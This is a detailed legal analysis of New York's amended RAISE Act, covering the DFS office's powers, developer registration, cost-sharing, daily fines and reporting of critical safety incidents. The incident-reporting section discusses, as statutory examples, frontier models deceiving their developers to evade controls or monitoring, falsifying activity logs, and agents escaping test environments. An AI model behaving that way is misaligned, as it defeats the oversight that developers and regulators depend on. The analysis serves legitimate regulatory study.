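The more important limit is that section 1429 lets the office make developers disclose more, but does not let it decide how safe a model has to be. The New York State Legislature's findings in the amendment support this reading, because they state an intent to "create more transparency" and leave due care to the developers. For example, Hochul said in September that the state was considering kill switches. The office could probably require a large developer to report whether it has a way to shut down a model that is out of control, but the state would need a new law to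 make the developer build one.

Some rules would be borderline. A regulation requiring every large developer to publish its results on a specified biological weapons test would in effect require the test, and developers would probably challenge it on that ground. A regulation requiring them to publish results only if they chose to run the test would be easier to defend, but it would give them a reason not to run it.

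The office could also use its general power to clarify vague terms such as "substantially modified," which determines when a developer must publish a new transparency report. But the Act leaves it to each large developer to decide in its framework what counts as a substantial modification, so developers could object to a regulation that imposed a single test.

The most useful rule would probably be one requiring developers to give the office unredacted copies of their frameworks. The office could try this because a developer's right to redact applies when it "publishes" a document, according to the New York State Senate's text of section 1421, and sending a document privately to a regulator is not publishing it. Such a rule would restore much of the access that state officials had under the signed bill. However, section 1422 exempts incident reports and internal-risk reports from New York's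 public records law, but not frameworks. An unredacted framework in the office's files would depend on the law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, and developers would want to settle whether those apply before handing one over.

### Guidance and regulations so far

By early December 2026 DFS appears to have issued guidance and opened a filing system, but no binding regulations under the Act.

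The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The article also draws on the office's web page, which closely follows the statute in explaining when the 72-hour reporting period starts. According to National Law Review's compliance guide, which dates from after 17 November, "current DFS guidance" is that large developers should file their summaries of internal risk within thirty days of the end of each calendar quarter, a detail the Act leaves out. The guide also says that DFS directs large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

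Neither the guide nor Infobae mentions a regulation. One may still exist, but a guide to what companies must do by January would probably have mentioned it.

A valid regulation has the force of law, whereas guidance tells developers how the office reads the Act, and a developer can argue that the reading is wrong. If a developer filed its summary 35 days after the end of a quarter, the office would have to show that the developer breached the statute itself, which requires a summary "every three months" or on another agreed schedule. The office can also change the thirty-day date much faster in guidance than in a regulation, because New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it.

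Registration is a partial exception. Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so developers may have to answer the questions on the portal's form even if no regulation requires them to.

### What the office cannot do

The office does not approve frameworks or models. Large developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites and do not have to file either with the state. The office cannot reject a weak framework, delay a release, or order a model off the market.

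Section 1428 comes closest to a licence, because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and a paid cost assessment. But the section lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and it gives the office no ground for refusing a company that files accurately and pays, even if its models are dangerous.

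Article 44-B also contains no express power to inspect a developer's premises, demand its records, question its staff or issue a subpoena. Each large developer must name a contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, but the Act does not say that the developer must answer them. Failing to reply would not breach any provision of the article, though an evasive reply could if it contained a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

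DFS's general statute, the Financial Services Law, might fill part of this gap. DFS can subpoena documents and witnesses when it investigates the financial industry, but it is unclear whether it could do the same to an AI developer. One argument that it could is that the office sits inside the department, under the superintendent. Another is that Section 1428 provides for the office to hold hearings before it fines anybody, and a hearing is hard to run without some way to obtain evidence.

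The argument against using Financial Services Law powers seems stronger for anything beyond that. The legislature wrote that law for financial products and services, put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law, and did not connect the two. Article 44-B does refer by name to the state's public records and economic development laws, so the drafters were willing to borrow from other statutes. A subpoena about a false registration filing would be defensible, but a bank-style examination of a developer's safety testing would be much harder to justify. No court has had to decide the question because the Act is not yet in force.

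No section of the Act tells the office to judge how safe a developer is, though most readers would expect this from Hochul's December 2025 announcement, carried by EIN Presswire, which promised an office that "will assess large frontier developers". The only assessment of developers that article 44-B assigns to DFS is financial. Section 1428 says that they "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" for the cost of running the Act. The office's staff can still read published frameworks and form a view, as can any member of the public.

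The office can make rules, as Senator Gounardes's announcement on the New York State Senate site says. The announcement is also roughly right that the office can charge fees, although the Act has DFS as a whole charge them. The office can enforce only the registration requirements, by fining a company $1,000 a day, so the announcement's claim that it will "enforce the law" is too broad. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the Attorney General has to seek the much larger penalties in court.

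Law firms have also had difficulty describing the office's role. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* says the office will oversee the law's "implementation and enforcement", which suggests a larger role than the Act gives it. Davis Polk is more careful, saying the office will administer the Act and "enforce certain provisions".

Strengthening the regulator would require another statute. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. It might also limit the computing power that AI companies use.

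### DIGIT and its staff

The office that opened the portal is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a name that does not appear in the Act. Hochul proposed it in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, a week after legislators introduced the chapter amendment. She described it as the state's "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", a role that covers much more than frontier models. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) predicted that DIGIT would coordinate policy under laws on social media, chatbots, algorithmic pricing and AI-generated performers, and noted that the announcement gave no details of its structure or authority. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, welcomed the proposal on the day of the address as a "clear, consistent framework".

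A later release, the New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, says that DIGIT will "first focus" on regulating large frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The two plans have therefore merged, and DIGIT is the office that section 1420 describes, with extra duties that the governor has added.

Some of DIGIT's powers do not extend to its work outside the RAISE Act. It can make rules under section 1429 only to implement article 44-B, so it would need authority from another law to regulate chatbots for children. Developers pay the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and they would have a good objection if DFS charged them for DIGIT's work on social media.

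On 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as Deputy Director for the RAISE Act. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company, and teaches compliance as an adjunct professor at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. His experience suits the office's work of making companies file accurate documents on time. It is less obviously suited to judging whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and other staff will have to supply that knowledge.

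The appointment came a little over three months before the law takes effect. WRFA reports that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join over the following weeks and months. The state's information technology office and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services were also helping.

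The office's eventual size is unclear. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the Act, covering computer systems and a compliance team. It does not say how much would go to each, and it notes that officials had not given a final headcount. The $10.4 million figure is plausible but rests on this one secondary report.

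### The Binghamton centre

Hochul's response to the shortage of technical expertise is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. It opened at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), on 10 November, the same day as the portal. The Paypers and Infobae report that it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks.

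In January, the New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* announced $55 million for the centre: a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million in research capital from SUNY. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that will provide the centre's computing power. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) names Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University, as interim directors.

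About eighty researchers will take part. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, they will test whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Morrisett gave CBS News the more technical example of using formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves) to stop AI agents escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

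The centre has no enforcement powers, although CBS News describes it as a way "to police tech companies". Article 44-B does not mention it, so developers have no duty under the Act to give it access to a model, answer its questions or act on its findings. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. These include models whose internal-use risks large developers must report to the office in confidence.

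DIGIT might want to show the centre those confidential summaries, but the Act makes this difficult. The office must limit access to "personnel authorized to know the information", though it may share summaries with other "governmental entities". A centre at a state university arguably qualifies as one, but many of its researchers may work for private universities such as Cornell and Columbia. The office would need to determine who counts as authorised before sharing anything.

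The Act requires companies only to publish their frameworks, although The Paypers describes them as "submitted by companies". Unless DIGIT adopts a regulation under section 1429 requiring submission, the centre will review the same redacted documents that the public can read.

The office's reviews could still be valuable. A researcher who runs evaluations professionally can recognize flaws that a compliance lawyer would often miss, such as a test in a framework that would not detect the danger it is meant to measure. Because the Act sets no standard of adequacy, a highly critical review would not by itself put the developer in breach. But it could give the Attorney General grounds to argue that the framework lacks the required detail or that the developer has not followed it, and the office could use it in its annual report.

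### Why a financial regulator

DFS is a surprising place to put oversight of biological weapons risk and software that escapes human control. California gave its reporting role to its Office of Emergency Services. New York could have chosen its homeland security division, since the signed bill already gave that division access to developers' safety protocols.

The best reason for choosing DFS is its experience with Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation for financial institutions. Since 2017, Part 500 has required companies that DFS licenses to run a cybersecurity programme and report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours. The RAISE Act places similar requirements on AI developers, so DFS already has staff who know how to receive such reports, keep them confidential and identify what they leave out. In Hochul's announcement, Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow also called DFS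 "a leader" in rules for the responsible use of AI by financial companies. She was describing her own department, and a bank's use of AI to decide on loans has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a new agency would have had no regulatory record to draw on.

DFS also has a reputation for toughness. It can press banks and insurers hard because they need its permission to do business and it has the power to examine them. The Act gives the office no comparable power over AI companies. In an alert in the National Law Review, the law firm Jones Walker tells AI developers to expect examinations as intense as those banks face under Part 500, with detailed document requests and settlements that force companies to change how they operate. This prediction is probably wrong, at least under the present text. The alert dates from 2 January 2026, before legislators had introduced the amendment, and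 it attributes several duties from the signed bill to the new law.

The Part 500 comparison also has a substantive weakness. Part 500 sets minimum security requirements, and DFS can tell a bank that it has not met them. Under the RAISE Act, each developer writes its own standard, so DFS's experience of enforcing fixed requirements helps less.

The Act gives DFS authority over large AI developers in general, "not just those in financial services", as Alston & Bird points out. The department therefore has to learn a new industry while it supervises its old ones, and DIGIT has other technology laws to take on. An emergency agency would also have lacked some technical knowledge, but it would have been better prepared to act on a report of imminent danger.

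On balance, DFS is a reasonable place for the office the Act creates, whose job is to register companies, collect reports, protect secrets and write disclosure rules. The objections would carry more weight if the legislature later gave the office power to evaluate models or block releases, because that work would require scientists more than bank examiners.

The choice also has a political drawback. The superintendent answers to the governor, so a future governor who disliked the law could leave the office short of staff and let its rulemaking power go unused. The Act requires the annual report and the review of developers' incident reports, but sets no minimum for how thorough either must be.

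## Registering with the office and paying its costs

Section 1428 contains all the rules on registration and the related payments (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). They apply only to large frontier developers. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a large frontier developer that already complies with it must still register and pay in New York.

A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and pays its share of the state's costs. The developer must therefore file before doing any of these things, as Cybersecurity Law Report points out. The prohibition covers much more than selling access, so a developer that only trains its model in a New York data centre must also register. The prohibition begins "Except as otherwise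 provided in this section", but the section contains no exceptions, so a developer that files late has no grace period.

### What the statement contains

Section 1428 lists four kinds of information:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State;
- certain owners;
- a first, second and third contact, with their details, to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

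The office can ask for more through its form, but the statute does not require a developer to name its models, describe its safety practices or state its revenue. Only the list of owners should take much work to prepare.

When it files, a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is usually the person who benefits from the shares, even if they are in someone else's name, so an investor cannot avoid being listed by holding its stake through a nominee. A publicly traded developer lists only those who own 50% or more.

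Larkmoor is the invented Boston company that becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Suppose its founder owns 30%, a pension fund owns 12%, and many small investors own the rest. One of these investors held 8% in 2024 and has since sold down to 3%. Larkmoor must list the founder and the fund as current owners and the early investor as a former one. If Larkmoor then sold shares on the stock market and the founder kept 30%, its next statement would list nobody.

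There is a fair reason for the gap between 5% and 50%. US securities law already requires investors who own more than 5% of a listed American company to report their stakes publicly, while the owners of a private company can stay unknown. The ownership list also helps the office identify a company's affiliates, which count toward the $500 million revenue test.

The two rules overlap when a public company owns an AI subsidiary. The 5% rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, and the 50% rule applies if either is publicly traded. A wholly owned subsidiary has no traded shares, so it may fall under both. On a strict reading, it would have to name its parent and trace anyone who owns 5% of the parent. The office will probably accept the parent's name alone, but it should say so in its instructions.

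### When a developer must renew

A disclosure statement lasts at most two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or if the information in the last statement materially changes.

The Act does not define "material", and it gives developers no time to act after a change. By contrast, a developer has thirty days to publish a material change to its safety framework. If a new investor bought 6% of Larkmoor in June 2028, Larkmoor's statement would arguably be out of date on the day of the sale. A private company that raises money several times a year could spend a good deal of time refiling. The easiest fix would be for the office to allow, say, thirty days through a rule or guidance.

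The trigger for transferred models is odd because the statement does not have to mention any models. A developer that sold one of its three models would have to renew a statement in which nothing had changed. The buyer might not have to file anything, since a company that has only bought a frontier model may not count as a frontier developer. The office could therefore learn that a registered developer had transferred a model without learning who received it.

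### The portal

The portal has been open since 10 November. According to the National Law Review, a developer first sets up access, then confirms that the person filing has authority to act for the company, and submits the information.

DFS tells developers to file by 1 January 2027, a deadline that follows from the statute, which prohibits operating without a statement from that day. WRFA reported in September that developers would be "required to register" from November, but that was only when they could start. A developer that files on 31 December is on time. Because the deadline is New Year's Day, a company that has not arranged its access by the end of December may have trouble getting help.

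DFS has recent experience with a similar portal, DFS Connect. The department's acting superintendent told the legislature that insurers already used it to submit filings and manage licence renewals, and that DFS had begun that week to run its examinations of banks and virtual currency companies through it (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The RAISE Act portal will be much simpler to run, with probably a few dozen users at most.

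### The public list

The office must keep and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named any, and it has no duty to do so until section 1428 takes effect. The Paypers and Infobae give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register, but neither reports that they have.

It is unclear how much the list will contain. The Act requires the office to leave out the three contacts and mentions no other omission. That instruction would be unnecessary if the list contained only company names, so the legislature may have expected the office to publish addresses and owners too. For a private AI company, this would put every investor with 5% or more on a government website. If the office instead read its duty narrowly and published only company names, a journalist could still request the full statements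 under New York's public records law. Disclosure statements, like frameworks, have no specific exemption from that law, so a developer that wanted to keep its owners secret would have to rely on the general exceptions.

The list will be less useful for spotting companies that break the rules, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a missing company has ignored the law or falls below the revenue or computing threshold.

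### The cost assessment

Section 1428 has DFS charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the Act. DFS already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, but the arrangement is new to AI companies.

The costs include "all direct and indirect costs, of administering the obligations imposed by this article", which covers all of article 44-B. DFS can bill for reviewing incident reports, so Cybersecurity Law Report's description of the charge as paying for the "disclosure obligations" is too narrow. Indirect costs would normally include a share of rent, computer systems and senior managers' time.

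Dividing those indirect costs may cause disputes. Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", with a remit covering digital safety in general. Marc Gilman's salary is easy to classify because his job is devoted to the RAISE Act. It is harder to classify the salary of a DFS lawyer who spends one day a week on the Act, or the cost of office space shared with DIGIT's other staff. The Attorney General's spending on lawsuits is probably not chargeable, because suing a developer is enforcement rather than administration.

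The best available guide to the total is the $10.4 million budget figure from Finance.ua, but it is a poor guide to the first bills. New York's financial year ends on 31 March, so if the figure is for the current year, the state will have spent much of it before the Act takes effect. Developers could object to paying for that period, arguing that nobody can administer obligations that do not yet exist. DFS could reply that it had to build the portal before anyone could use it. Some of the money is also for setting up computer systems, a cost that would not recur every year.

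DFS does not appear to have published a formula for dividing the costs. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters, using invented companies and figures and assuming a chargeable cost of $10 million a year.

| Developer | Group revenue | Equal shares | Shares weighted by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | $620 million | $2.5 million | $100,000 |
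| Tessaly | $5.58 billion | $2.5 million | $900,000 |
| Quenby | $24.8 billion | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Ostrane | $31 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million |

With equal shares, Larkmoor pays 0.4% of its revenue and Ostrane pays 0.008%. With revenue weighting, every company pays about 0.016%.

DFS would also have to decide which revenue to count. Suppose Ostrane is a conglomerate that earns only $3.1 billion from AI, while the other three companies earn all their revenue from it. If DFS counted only AI revenue, Ostrane's bill would fall from $5 million to about $910,000, and Quenby's would rise from $4 million to about $7.3 million. The bills would also differ if DFS used revenue from New York customers or computing power.

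Weighting by group revenue seems the most natural reading. The Act already uses group revenue to decide which companies are large, so every company that has to pay has already worked out the figure. Equal shares are simpler and would not require private companies to tell DFS what they earn. They also make some sense on cost, because processing Larkmoor's registration takes about as much work as processing Ostrane's. But the legislature could easily have specified equal shares if it had wanted them, and they would be harsh on a company whose revenue had only just passed $500 million.

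Whatever base is used to divide the costs, each registered developer pays more when fewer register. If Ostrane did not register and DFS did not notice, the other three would each pay $3.33 million under equal shares. Registered developers will therefore have a financial reason to check the public list and tell the office who is missing.

A regulation would be a safer way to set the formula than guidance, though the Act splits the job awkwardly. It makes "the department" responsible for the charge but gives the office inside it the power to write regulations. No "required share" exists until DFS sends out bills, so a developer that has registered on time should not be in breach on 1 January for having paid nothing.

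### The daily fine

The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The statute covers most of this. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one. It can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed".

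Suppose Larkmoor should have registered on 1 January 2028 but registers on 1 March. It has gone sixty days without a statement, so the office can fine it $60,000. If DFS had already billed Larkmoor for its share and the payment was overdue, the office could add that share to the fine. Using the invented figures in the table, Larkmoor would owe $160,000 in total if DFS weighted the shares by revenue, or $2.56 million if it made them equal.

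A hearing must come before the fine, but under the text, every day without the filing counts toward the amount. A company that spends 200 days arguing that it is not a large frontier developer, and loses, could owe $200,000. A company with a doubtful case therefore has a reason to file before disputing its status.

The false information rule applies even if the company did not know the information was false and even if the error is minor, so a wrong street address would count. But the daily fine is for failing to correct the error, and the office would find it hard to justify fining a company for days before anyone had noticed the mistake.

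The Act is more lenient about late payment than about missing filings and uncorrected information, which carry the $1,000 daily fine. If a developer doesn't pay, the office can levy an amount equal to the debt, which could mean either the debt itself or a penalty of the same size on top of it. The first reading is more likely, because the Act calls the daily fine "a civil penalty" and calls this only "an amount". If so, a developer that registers on time and pays a year late owes only the original debt, without interest. It would still be violating the prohibition on operating without paying its share, but section 1428 adds no penalty for that.

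The fine is a very weak deterrent. Larkmoor's annual revenue of $620 million is about $1.7 million a day, so its sixty-day fine equals less than an hour's revenue. A company that stayed unregistered for a whole year would owe only $365,000 in daily fines. By comparison, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of certain duties.

For most developers this will not matter. Registration costs them little, the public would soon notice if a well-known AI company were missing from the list, and their lawyers would not want them operating illegally over a form. The fine needs to deter the few companies that have a reason not to register. One might want to hide its investors. Another might be close to 10^26 operations and reluctant to concede that the Act covers it, since registering would also mean accepting the framework and internal-risk duties. If costs were split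 equally, such a company would save $2.5 million a year in the table's example by deciding that it was just below the threshold. Daily fines would take nearly seven years to reach that amount. If the office caught the company, it could also claim the unpaid assessments, so the main deterrent is the chance of being caught, but the office has no express power to demand computing records.

A flat fine of $1,000 a day suits a small business that forgets to file a form, but the Act doesn't require small businesses to register. The legislature could have tied the fine to revenue or made it rise over time.

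### The undefined "large frontier model"

The penalty clause also contains a drafting mistake. It applies when any person develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The Act defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but not a large frontier model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the Act's only size threshold for models, 10^26 operations, and every frontier model has passed it.

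A developer facing a fine could argue that the clause must refer to something bigger than an ordinary frontier model, and that the office cannot fine anybody under it because the Act does not say how much bigger. Courts tend to read penalties narrowly, which helps this argument a little.

It would probably still fail. The section begins by forbidding large frontier developers to operate frontier models without a statement, and the penalty clause is plainly meant to enforce that rule. "Large frontier model" is therefore most sensibly read as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Otherwise there would be no fine for breaching the filing duty, and courts try not to read a clause in a way that makes it useless.

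The words "any person" cause a similar problem. Read literally, they cover a New York bank that runs its customer service on an unregistered developer's model, because the bank is operating a model with no disclosure on file. But the fine applies for each day that the company "fails to file a disclosure as required by this section", and the section does not require the bank to file anything. The phrase "as required by this section" also protects smaller frontier developers.

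The mistake affects only missing filings. The clause covers false information and nonpayment separately, and neither depends on model size. Section 1428 shows other signs of hasty drafting, such as a reference to "such owner" where it must mean the developer, which suggests that the drafters adapted part of it from another law.

The office could give developers fair warning by adopting a regulation that explains how it reads the phrase. But a regulation cannot create a penalty that the statute does not authorise, so a court would still make the final decision. The legislature could settle the question by replacing "a large frontier model" with "a frontier model" and "any person" with "any large frontier developer".

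## Reporting safety incidents and internal risks

Section 1422 requires every frontier developer, including smaller developers that do not have to register, to report critical safety incidents to the office. It also requires large frontier developers to send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. How much the office learns will depend mainly on the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes many events that a developer's own safety staff would treat as serious.

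### The four kinds of incident

Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's online code, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
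- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The theft of a leading model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, is therefore not reportable under this heading unless it leads to a death or an injury. If the thieves used the model six months later in an attack that injured someone, the theft would become a critical safety incident only then. The developer might never learn that its model was used, because a stolen model runs on someone else's computers.

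A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, and the injury does not have to be serious. If a frontier model running a warehouse ignored its operators' commands and a robot broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. The Act does not define "loss of control", so less obvious cases will be hard to classify. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself and he does. The developer did not want the model to behave that way but could still switch it off or retrain it, so the better reading is that the developer had not lost control. Otherwise, almost any malfunction that injured someone would count. The National Law Review's compliance guide similarly advises that an inaccurate answer or a malfunction does not automatically qualify.

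The wording on catastrophic risk is also ambiguous. A catastrophic risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, but a model might give expert help with a biological weapon that is then used in an attack that kills ten people. On one reading, the catastrophic risk did not materialise because too few people died. On another, the risk of mass casualties was real and the ten deaths are harm that resulted from it. The first reading is more natural, since a risk usually materialises when the feared outcome happens, but it could leave a developer with no duty to report a fatal biological attack that its model had made possible. The office should settle this in guidance, and any sensible developer would report such an attack in the meantime.

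Deception is the only one of the four that requires no harm, so it is the Act's only provision for reporting near misses. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that falsely claims to have finished a programming task has deceived its user, but it has not tried to escape supervision. A model that falsifies its activity logs to hide what it is doing probably meets both conditions.

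The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers test for deception by giving a model a reason and an opportunity to lie, so without this exception the companies that tested most would file the most reports. But the exception also means a developer does not have to report the result of such a test as an incident, even though it may be the best available evidence that a model is dangerous.

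Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's last assessment, an earlier model or a world without the model. A developer that had already rated its model very dangerous could argue that the deception had not increased the risk.

### The signed bill's wider definition

The signed bill used a broader term, "safety incident". According to Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, which preserves the old text, this meant a known case of critical harm or any of the following:

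- a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

These four counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That condition would have excluded trivial events, such as an employee sharing a password, but it did not require an injury. The theft by a foreign intelligence service would almost certainly have been reportable.

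The amended Act is broader than the signed bill in two respects. It requires reports from every frontier developer, not only large ones, and it covers the warehouse worker's broken arm, which might not have been evidence of a risk of critical harm. These gains are small compared with the loss, because incident reporting is most useful when it reveals a weakness before anyone has died from it, and the amended Act mostly requires reports only after an injury.

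New York took the new definition from California's SB 53, which lists the same four kinds of incident in the same words, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The legislature's negotiators regained their deadline, but it now applies to a much shorter list of events.

| | Signed bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Safety incident | Critical safety incident | Same as SB 53 |
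| Near misses | Four broad kinds | Deception of the developer only | Same as SB 53 |
| Who must report | Large developers | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General and homeland security division | California's Office of Emergency Services | The office in DFS |

### What goes into a report

Under section 1422, as published by the New York State Senate, a report must give the date of the safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The signed bill required the first three items. Counsel Stack's copy of California's SB 53 lists all four, so a developer can draft one report for both states.

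The list does not require a developer to name the model, say how many people were hurt or explain what it has done to prevent another such incident. A developer could comply by describing a fatal loss of control in two sentences. Short reports make a 72-hour deadline realistic, but the office will often have to ask for more information, and the Act does not expressly require the developer to answer.

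A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but it does not have to, even if the new facts show that the incident was much worse than first reported. The office could make updates mandatory by regulation, since the Act gives further information after an incident as an example of what a rule might require.

Developers that publish their weights may know little about what happens to a model after someone else modifies it. Hochul addressed this in her approval message, saying that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" (quoted in Kearns, Dharia and Lewis, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Section 1422 does not include that sentence, so developers can still describe the limits of what they know but have no special protection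 for doing so.

### Reports from the public

The Department of Financial Services says the public can report critical safety incidents to the office once the Act is in effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site.

In principle, a public report contains the same four items as a developer's. Most people could not explain why an event meets the statutory definition or say whether the model was in internal use, so the office will have to accept incomplete reports if it wants the public to report incidents. The Act does not require the office to review public reports. This is reasonable, because a public form on AI safety will attract complaints about wrong answers and lost accounts.

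The most valuable public reports would probably come from developers' employees, who could tell the office about an incident their employer had decided not to report. The amended Act lets them do this but does not protect them from retaliation, so they would have to rely on other laws.

The exemption from New York's public records law covers any incident report submitted under section 1422, so it probably also applies to reports from the public. A journalist could not use a records request to find out what an employee had told the office. But the exemption applies only to the state's copies, so it does not stop a developer or a member of the public from publishing a report.

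### The 24-hour disclosure

When a developer finds that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, even if the incident began earlier.

The Act lets the developer choose which authority receives the 24-hour notice. DFS would rarely be suitable, because it cannot evacuate a building or arrest anyone. For a threatened biological attack in Ohio, a developer in San Francisco might call the FBI or the Ohio authorities, and the office in New York might not hear of it for another two days. Infobae reports that, according to DFS's web page, the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

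The biggest weakness of the Act's 24-hour duty is that it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has already happened. If criminals stole a model's weights and the developer learned that they planned to use the model to poison a water supply the next day, the duty would not apply, because no one had yet been injured. It would apply if the criminals had already injured one person and were about to injure others. The fourth kind, deception, requires no prior injury, so a developer that caught its model hiding preparations for an attack would have to give warning before anyone was hurt.

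The phrase "as required by law" is also unclear, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) repeats it without explaining it. The phrase could mean that a developer must also follow any other law on how to notify the authority. It could also mean that a developer must disclose only where another law already requires it, in which case the 24-hour rule would add almost nothing. The first reading makes more sense because the sentence uses the words "shall disclose".

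Developers would very probably call the police in an emergency even without the rule. The rule matters most for a company that is worried about publicity and wants a few more days to investigate.

### The 72-hour clock

The 72-hour period starts with either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the developer learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

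Suppose Larkmoor, the invented Boston company, finds evidence at 09:00 on Monday that supports a reasonable belief that its model has been falsifying activity logs to get around the company's security controls. A review panel reaches its determination at 15:00 on Wednesday.

| Starting point | When it happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts support a reasonable belief | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
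| Larkmoor reaches its determination | Wednesday 15:00 | Saturday 15:00 |

Section 1422 joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which one governs. Larkmoor could argue that it may meet either deadline, so a report on Saturday morning is on time. It could cite Hochul's approval message, which mentioned only a determination, and her announcement on EIN Presswire, where the 72 hours run from "determining that an incident occurred".

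Thursday at 09:00 is still the better answer. If a developer could always wait for its own determination, it could extend the deadline by delaying the meeting, and the reasonable-belief clause would matter only to a company that never reached a determination. That would undo much of what the legislature's negotiators won, since they wanted a deadline that did not depend on certainty. Hochul's December statements carry little weight against the text the legislature passed in March.

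On this reading, the determination clause matters less, because a company that has determined that an incident occurred will nearly always have had good reason to believe it earlier. The clause would still help if Larkmoor and the state disagreed about when the evidence became strong enough, because the reporting clock could have started no later than the date of the determination.

So Larkmoor has eighteen hours to file after its panel decides. If the panel had met on Thursday afternoon, the deadline would already have passed. The National Law Review advises companies to assess whether they have enough facts while still investigating, rather than assume they can wait for final confirmation. They can file what they know and amend it later.

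The test is objective, so the reporting period can start even if nobody at Larkmoor has yet concluded that a safety incident occurred. A single unexplained alert would not be enough to start it, because the alert might be a software fault. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so Larkmoor should assume that the period starts when its engineers learn the facts, not when they tell the lawyers. Article 44-B does not exclude nights or weekends from the period.

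DFS staff will have to adjust to this. The department's cybersecurity rule for financial companies also has a 72-hour deadline, but Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* quotes it as running from "determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred". A bank can therefore investigate for longer before the 72 hours begin.

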